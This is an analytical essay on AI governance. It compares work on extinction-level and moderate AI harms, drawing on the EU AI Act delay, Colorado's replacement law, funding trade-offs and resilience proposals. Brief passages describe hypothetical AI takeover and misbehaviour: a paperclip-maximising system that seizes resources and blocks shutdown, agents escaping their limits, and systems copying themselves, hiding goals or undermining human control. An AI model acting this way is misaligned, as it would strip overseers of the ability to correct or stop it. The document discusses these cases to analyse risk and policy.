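The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. ComplexDiscovery notes that the Commission's AI Office gained its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026, the day the high-risk duties should have begun. The difference in administrative work is enough to explain why only the high-risk duties were delayed. The AI Office can supervise a handful of model developers by itself, whereas the high-risk duties need standards for many industries and inspectors in 27 countries. The delay is therefore not proof that the EU now puts extreme risks first.

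The delay is also part of a much wider campaign to simplify European law. *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), mentions ten simplification packages since February 2025, on subjects that include farming, chemicals and cars. Fear of superintelligence is not a plausible reason for simplifying farming rules. The timing fits the distraction argument poorly too. The Commission proposed delaying the rules on moderate harms in November 2025, when official interest in extinction was falling. According to Brookings, policymakers had already moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit earlier that year.

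Legislators also strengthened some protections in the same regulation. They banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. They let more companies, under strict conditions, use sensitive personal data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias.

The official reasons may be incomplete. Few people have the skills to write technical standards, and some of them may have gone to work on extreme risks instead. That would be a kind of distraction, but showing that it happened would require evidence about where those experts went.

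### Why Colorado replaced its law

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American state law on AI. It would have required organisations to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026. In April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, and in May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mostly requires companies to inform people (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

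The new law still offers some protection through the main duties listed in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Organisations must tell people when a covered tool plays a part in an important decision about them. Someone who gets an unfavourable decision can ask for an explanation, correct false personal data and request a human review. But the law creates no new right to sue, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give an offender 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. A rejected applicant can now more easily find out that software was involved, but still has to rely on older laws to prove discrimination.

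Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing worry about overregulation, also visible in the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and in Europe's delay. The pressure has continued in a letter for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), which asks the state for at least 12 more months after it publishes its final rules and objects that the state has not estimated their cost to businesses. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations have asked for stronger rules.

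None of these reasons has anything to do with extinction. The difference in who must comply better explains why California's SB 53 survived and Colorado's first law did not. SB 53 applies to the very few developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it mainly requires them to publish their safety plans and report to the state. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that Colorado's rules cover organisations of every size, including nonprofits. A law that burdens thousands of employers meets more opposition, and the replacement moved Colorado closer to the disclosure rules that California had found easier to pass.

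### Do companies gain from talk of extinction?

Loi and colleagues suspect that AI companies like to discuss extreme risks because they have little to lose by it. If superintelligence never arrives, the companies lose nothing, and if it arrives and destroys humanity, their profits no longer matter. Meanwhile, they can present themselves as responsible while avoiding blame for current harms.

This would explain why a company might prefer vague warnings to a rule about biased hiring tools, but not why it would welcome binding rules on extreme risks. Many companies did not welcome them. Industry groups, including TechNet, opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Business groups have resisted regulation of both kinds of harm, so rules on one don't give them an easy way to avoid rules on the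 other.

xAI fits the critics' suspicion better. Its founder, Elon Musk, backed the September 2026 call for a slowdown in AI development. But xAI has challenged Colorado's AI law in court, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that the challenge could delay the law's replacement. Someone can sincerely fear extinction and also think a discrimination law is badly written. Still, a company's concern about extreme risks doesn't show how it will respond to rules on moderate ones.

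People in industry have also made the distraction argument. Nick Clegg made it while he was Meta's president of global affairs, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the essay with Richards, is a vice president at Google. Meta also gives unrestricted money to Brookings, which states that donations do not influence its conclusions. A company that wants to release powerful models without outside tests has reason to call extreme risks a distraction, and a company that sells hiring software has reason to shift the discussion to superintelligence. Such motives are a poor guide to whether an argument is right.

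### The cost that remains if nobody is distracted

The critics' strongest argument rests on opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up. With a fixed budget, money spent on one kind of harm cannot be spent on the other. This is true even if everyone involved understands both perfectly, so the argument does not depend on distraction.

Suppose a foundation has $1 million to spend, and a biased screening tool is costing job applicants $100 million. The foundation could fund an audit programme that would prevent $10 million of that harm, but it expects research on extreme risks to prevent $20 million of harm, so it funds the research. If its estimates are right, this is the better choice by expected loss, but applicants still lose $10 million that the foundation could have saved them, and they are neither consulted nor compensated.

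Conversely, if the foundation pays for the audits, the people who might die in a catastrophe bear an expected loss of $20 million. An opportunity cost is therefore not enough to establish which harm should come first. Richards and colleagues point out that governments spend relatively little on deflecting asteroids because they consider other problems more pressing. That argument is good for a risk known to be tiny, but weaker for AI, because estimates of its risk are much higher and far less certain.

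Still, an auditor can measure what the applicants lose, while the $20 million depends on guesses about how likely a catastrophe is and how much research would help. If the research were a tenth as effective as the foundation expected, it would prevent $2 million of harm, and the audits would have been the better choice. The applicants may also belong to groups that already face discrimination, so a decision that looks neutral overall can leave the worst-off people worse off. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* similarly warns against a focus on existential risk that serves rich countries' fears. It gives the example of Kenya, where disinformation was already doing harm before large language models. A pandemic would also reach poorer countries, which would have fewer hospitals to cope with it, so people there have reason to want protection from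 both disinformation and pandemics.

Loi and colleagues would reject the foundation's calculation, because they think benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. On this view, a government must not tolerate discrimination just because it has found a more efficient use for the money. That is a good reason for every government to keep a minimum level of enforcement, whatever experts say about catastrophe. But rights alone don't determine how much to spend above that minimum, because people also have a right to life, and a government that ignored a serious danger of mass death would fail to protect it.

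How much the focus on extreme risks holds back work on moderate harms depends on what that work is short of. In Europe in 2026, it was short of standards and national authorities, not studies showing that hiring software can be biased. A political scientist who gave up research on treaties between nuclear powers would do little to fill those gaps, while an engineer who left a company's biosecurity team to write technical standards might help a great deal. Such engineers are also the hardest people for research on extreme risks to replace.

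## Can extreme and moderate risks be reduced separately?

A foundation that has to choose between auditing hiring software and preventing a catastrophe gives up less if either project also helps with the other problem. Moderate harms might build up until they cause a catastrophe, so reducing them could make one less likely. A single measure, such as an outside audit of an AI company, might also uncover both biased decisions and dangerous abilities.

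### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes between decisive and accumulative catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe comes from one abrupt, large-scale event. In the best-known example, a superintelligent AI asked to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources and stops anyone from switching it off. An accumulative catastrophe occurs when many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. The table gives Kasirzadeh's comparison.

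| | Decisive catastrophe | Accumulative catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each with local effects |
| Spread | Quickly, through almost every part of society | Through particular sectors, whose problems make one another worse |
| Why society cannot recover | The system keeps gaining power and nothing checks it | Institutions are already too weak when the shock comes |
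| Suggested safeguards | International monitoring, strict rules for advanced AI and a joint emergency response | Bodies that monitor each sector and share what they find |

Researchers usually treat smaller disruptions, such as disinformation, surveillance and lost jobs, as separate from existential risk. Kasirzadeh thinks safety research should pay as much attention to how these harms might combine as to how a superintelligent system might fail.

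Kasirzadeh likens the gradual process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total is dangerous. This comparison works only for harms that last. Carbon dioxide builds up because much of it stays in the air for centuries. A fraud adds to a growing problem only if its effects persist, as when the victims never trust a bank again.

### How small harms could lead to a collapse

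Kasirzadeh traces one pathway through an imagined world in 2040:

1. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made reasonable public debate almost impossible.
2. Criminals have taken over household devices and use them to attack power grids and communication networks.
3. Governments watch their citizens with AI, and people censor themselves and lose trust in institutions.
4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth.
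5. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents.
6. Financial markets crash, hospitals and communications fail, and riots break out.
7. Distrust and disinformation hinder repairs. Governments are too busy with their own crises to work together, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may collapse for good.

The scenario shows how problems in different parts of society could make one another worse, but some of its steps are extreme in themselves. A blackout across three continents would kill many people even in a healthy society. The last step also has little support. To the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, as Covid-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread everywhere, but because the world recovered, it does little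 to show that the damage would be permanent.

Other gradual scenarios could unfold without a cyberattack. In one from *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), AI displaces so many workers that people can no longer afford to meet their basic needs. This is hard to prevent at the source because capable AI is largely desirable. Governments would have to manage how AI enters the economy and ensure that people's needs are met. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a gradual loss of shared knowledge, in which synthetic information drowns out what people can verify. This might happen through many small decisions that each seem reasonable.

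To show that such a pathway is real, researchers would need evidence for each link:

- AI causes the weakening. For example, trust in elections falls further where voters see more AI-generated falsehoods, after allowing for other differences between places.
- The harms reinforce one another, so that a region with both high unemployment and heavy disinformation does worse than the two separate effects would predict.
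- Weakened places recover more slowly from similar shocks, such as blackouts of the same length.
- The damage lasts. If each crisis leads to repairs and better rules, harms will not accumulate.

Kasirzadeh proposes monitoring these combined effects, looking for early signs of a tipping point and simulating how problems spread. A simulation can show that certain assumptions lead to collapse, but researchers need real data to test those assumptions. The hypothesis is still largely untested. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) calls its own scenario an illustration, not evidence. It adds that slow harms may get less attention because a single catastrophe is easier to imagine.

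### Present-day AI as a risk factor

A moderate harm can also make another catastrophe more likely. Toby Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for anything that does this or weakens humanity's ability to respond. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons even if the war itself could not end civilisation.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, propose that AI already acts in this way, without any need for human-level systems. They describe several mechanisms:

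- **Rivalry between states.** A race to develop AI could make a nuclear first strike more likely, encourage work on biological weapons and lead developers to neglect safety.
- **Corporate power.** In 2021 Australia proposed making online platforms pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. Companies with this much influence might also block rules on catastrophic risks.
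- **Surveillance.** AI could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely, which would count as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition.
- **Disinformation.** Social media algorithms promote content that makes people angry. Voters become more polarised, and their representatives become less willing to compromise on laws against serious dangers. During a pandemic, false claims can also discourage people from getting vaccinated.
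- **Cyberattacks.** AI may help attackers more than defenders and so raise tensions between states.

These mechanisms are plausible, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present them as a hypothesis and do not estimate how much each one adds to the risk. They also mostly leave out AI's benefits. If AI speeds up vaccine development, for example, it might reduce the danger from pandemics by more than disinformation increases it.

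The size of the effect matters when deciding what to fund. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a severe pandemic this century and, if one happens, a 2 per cent chance that civilisation never recovers. The existential risk is then 0.2 per cent. If disinformation raises the chance of no recovery to 3 per cent, the existential risk rises to 0.3 per cent. The table compares three projects that start from this higher figure.

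| Project | Fall in existential risk |
|---|---|
| Undo half of the increase caused by disinformation | 0.05 percentage points |
| Undo a tenth of that increase | 0.01 points |
| Cut the chance of the pandemic from 10 to 9 per cent | 0.03 points |

Work on disinformation could therefore be better or worse than direct work on pandemics, even for someone who cares only about existential risk. Direct work would also prevent deaths in pandemics that civilisation recovered from, and work on disinformation would be useful even if no pandemic came.

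This reasoning gives some moderate harms more weight than others. Vaccine disinformation and weaknesses in power grids would probably count for more than a model reproducing a copyrighted song, because they directly affect how a society copes with disaster. Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social risks have existential implications.

Some researchers of catastrophic risk go further and argue that it no longer makes practical sense to work on existential risk and ignore everything else. Disinformation, cyberattacks, automation and the concentration of power already do harm, they argue, and each could grow into a catastrophe from which humanity might not recover. They also warn that people who get used to smaller failures may drift into larger ones. The Delphi panel would probably sympathise, since it gave all 24 of its risks some chance of catastrophe. But even if two risks are connected, working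 on one may not be an efficient way to reduce the other.

Brauner and Chan argue that present harms and extinction risk share two causes, which could be true even if small harms never accumulate. The first is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably do what people intend. For example, an American health system used an algorithm to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but the algorithm judged need by past spending. It discriminated against Black patients because less had been spent on them. A superhuman system that pursued the wrong goal would be a far more dangerous case of the same problem. The second cause is that competition pushes companies to release AI without enough safety checks, and few people hold them to account.

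Risks that share a cause may still need different solutions. The health system could choose a better measure of need, but that would not help engineers control an AI system that was hiding its goals. Rules that make companies test their products before release are more likely to help with both kinds of risk. Brauner and Chan acknowledge that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction.

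### Which measures help with both?

Some measures can reduce both extreme and moderate risks, while others mainly reduce one.

| Measure | Effect on extreme risks | Effect on moderate risks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Can reveal AI agents that escape their limits | Can reveal scams and faulty products | Someone has to recognise the incident and report it |
| Outside audits | Can find weapons skills or attempts to avoid human control | Can find bias and privacy failures | Auditors may miss problems they do not test for |
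| Liability | Encourages care, but only up to what a company can pay | Encourages care and compensates victims | Courts cannot collect damages after extinction |
| Security | Makes dangerous models harder to steal | Protects personal data | Authorised users can still cause harm |
| Screening for biological weapons knowledge | Makes an engineered pandemic less likely | Little, apart from preventing smaller attacks | Covers only one kind of danger |
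| Testing hiring software for bias | Little | Makes discrimination less likely | Covers only one kind of decision |

Even a shared measure has to be designed for both purposes. A law that requires companies to report only incidents that kill many people will not reveal discrimination. Brauner and Chan note that audits have already uncovered bias in facial recognition, and think audits could also detect AI systems that copy themselves or undermine human control. But auditors need different tests, and often different expertise, for each problem.

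Suppose an audit for bias and an audit for dangerous abilities each take 100 working days, including 40 days to get access to the model and learn how it works. A joint audit would need those 40 days only once, so it would take 160 days instead of 200. The company or regulator would still have to decide how to divide the other 120 days between the two kinds of testing.

Research methods can also carry over from one kind of risk to the other. Kasirzadeh's example is interpretability. Researchers who worried about unfair decisions wanted models whose reasoning people could understand, and researchers who worry about existential risk now study the internal workings of much larger models.

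### When the aims conflict

Limits on openly released models can reduce an extreme risk and make some moderate harms worse. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and change it. If it turns out that the model can help someone make a biological weapon, the developer cannot recall the copies. Banning open-weight releases would reduce this danger. But a hospital might then have to send patients' records to an AI company instead of analysing them on its own machines, and independent researchers would find it harder to check a model for bias.

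In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) finds a similar trade-off with small models. They are cheap, can run on a user's own device and may be easier to audit, but they could also give far more people access to dangerous abilities. Kembery cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about a thousandfold in five years. Rules that apply only above a certain amount of computing power would miss many of these models.

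Reducing one extreme risk can also increase another. Kembery discusses the concern that too much regulation could concentrate power. If only a few companies and governments controlled capable AI, a ban might make a biological attack less likely but a lasting authoritarian regime more likely.

A regulator could reduce the conflict by restricting only models with dangerous abilities and giving approved researchers access to them. This would work well if tests could reliably identify safe models. But current tests cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, as Bengio and colleagues warned. A cautious regulator would therefore restrict some harmless models, and people who could have used them would lose the benefits.

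Oversight of computing power can create a similar problem. Brauner and Chan want governments to monitor who uses large amounts of it and for what purpose. This could expose a secret attempt to build a dangerous system, but it could also give officials private information about companies and researchers.

### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

Between 2019 and 2021, several researchers proposed ways to bring together work on extreme and moderate risks. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued against treating immediate problems, such as privacy and bias, as disconnected from the risks of superhuman AI.

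Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, suggested that researchers stop dividing themselves into "near-term" and "long-term" camps. These labels mix up four separate choices:

- whether to study present AI systems or much more advanced ones
- whether to study immediate effects or those far in the future
- whether to study well-understood problems or speculative ones
- whether to study effects of every size or give priority to the largest

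Each choice is a matter of degree, and people can combine them in different ways. Someone might study both present systems and distant effects by asking how today's algorithms could entrench inequality for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the division into camps has led researchers to neglect such questions. They also suggest that much of the disagreement comes from a tension between working on the most extreme effects and the best-understood ones.

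They praise the preface of Dafoe's 2018 agenda for openly stating its focus on extreme risks, but add that it could have explained the reasoning further. Their scheme clarifies disagreements but doesn't resolve them. For example, two people can agree that they differ only about how much weight to give extreme effects and still want to spend the same grant differently.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose that the two groups cooperate without settling such disagreements. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. People make such an agreement when they support the same policy for different reasons, as the countries behind the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did. Stix and Maas suggest four areas for cooperation on AI:

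- rules for publishing research that others could misuse
- international limits on military AI
- protection against disinformation
- protection against surveillance and manipulation

For example, one researcher might worry about criminals who exploit vulnerable people, and another about the eventual release of a superhuman system. Both could support a review before publication.

Stix and Maas also use history to argue that experts have more influence when they are united. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defences agreed on specific goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited them. Nanotechnology researchers argued publicly in 2003 and, in Stix and Maas's view, missed a chance to influence policy. A few selected cases cannot show that unity explains the different outcomes, since the political circumstances also differed.

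Stix and Maas acknowledge several weaknesses in their proposal. An agreement may break down when the technology changes and the two groups' different reasons start to support different policies. It may also end a debate that would have led both groups to a better policy. If the groups agree only that developers should be "responsible", they may achieve nothing. Stix and Maas therefore want agreements on concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. They do not want the two groups to merge, because some projects will matter to only one of them.

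### Resilience and the reply from those who put extreme risks first

A more recent proposal emphasises helping society cope with harms over preventing particular ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risks and say it must become central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace at which it transforms society will be limited mainly by how fast people and organisations can change. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, society cannot rely only on making models safe or keeping them away from dangerous people.

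Resilience can reduce moderate and extreme risks together. Backup power protects a hospital from both a local software failure and a national cyberattack, and spare capacity to make vaccines helps whether a virus is natural or engineered. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that American power, water and other critical services are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against the risks.

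Resilience may not stay neglected for long. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". That is about 14 times what the main funders of AI safety are estimated to give in 2026. But the money may be spent over many years, and such a broad label could cover many kinds of work.

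People who put extreme risks first can accept all of these measures and still object that they don't cover the most severe dangers. Resilience helps survivors recover, so it can't help after extinction. It may also fail against a superhuman AI system that, unlike a flood or a software fault, works to defeat the repairs. Preventing such a disaster would require specialised work, for example on how to contain an AI system or verify an international treaty. Kasirzadeh's own proposal supports this objection, because it keeps central controls for decisive catastrophes and adds monitoring of gradual harms.

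A broad agenda can also take scarce experts away from work that few others can do. Suppose only ten people in a country can judge whether an AI model would help someone build a biological weapon, while a thousand can test hiring software for bias. If all ten spend half their time on hiring software, the country loses half its capacity to assess biological risks and gains only 0.5 per cent more capacity to test for bias. This is a strong argument for letting those ten specialise, but not for changing what the other thousand do. It is also much weaker for people such as security engineers and auditors, whose skills are useful against both kinds of harm.
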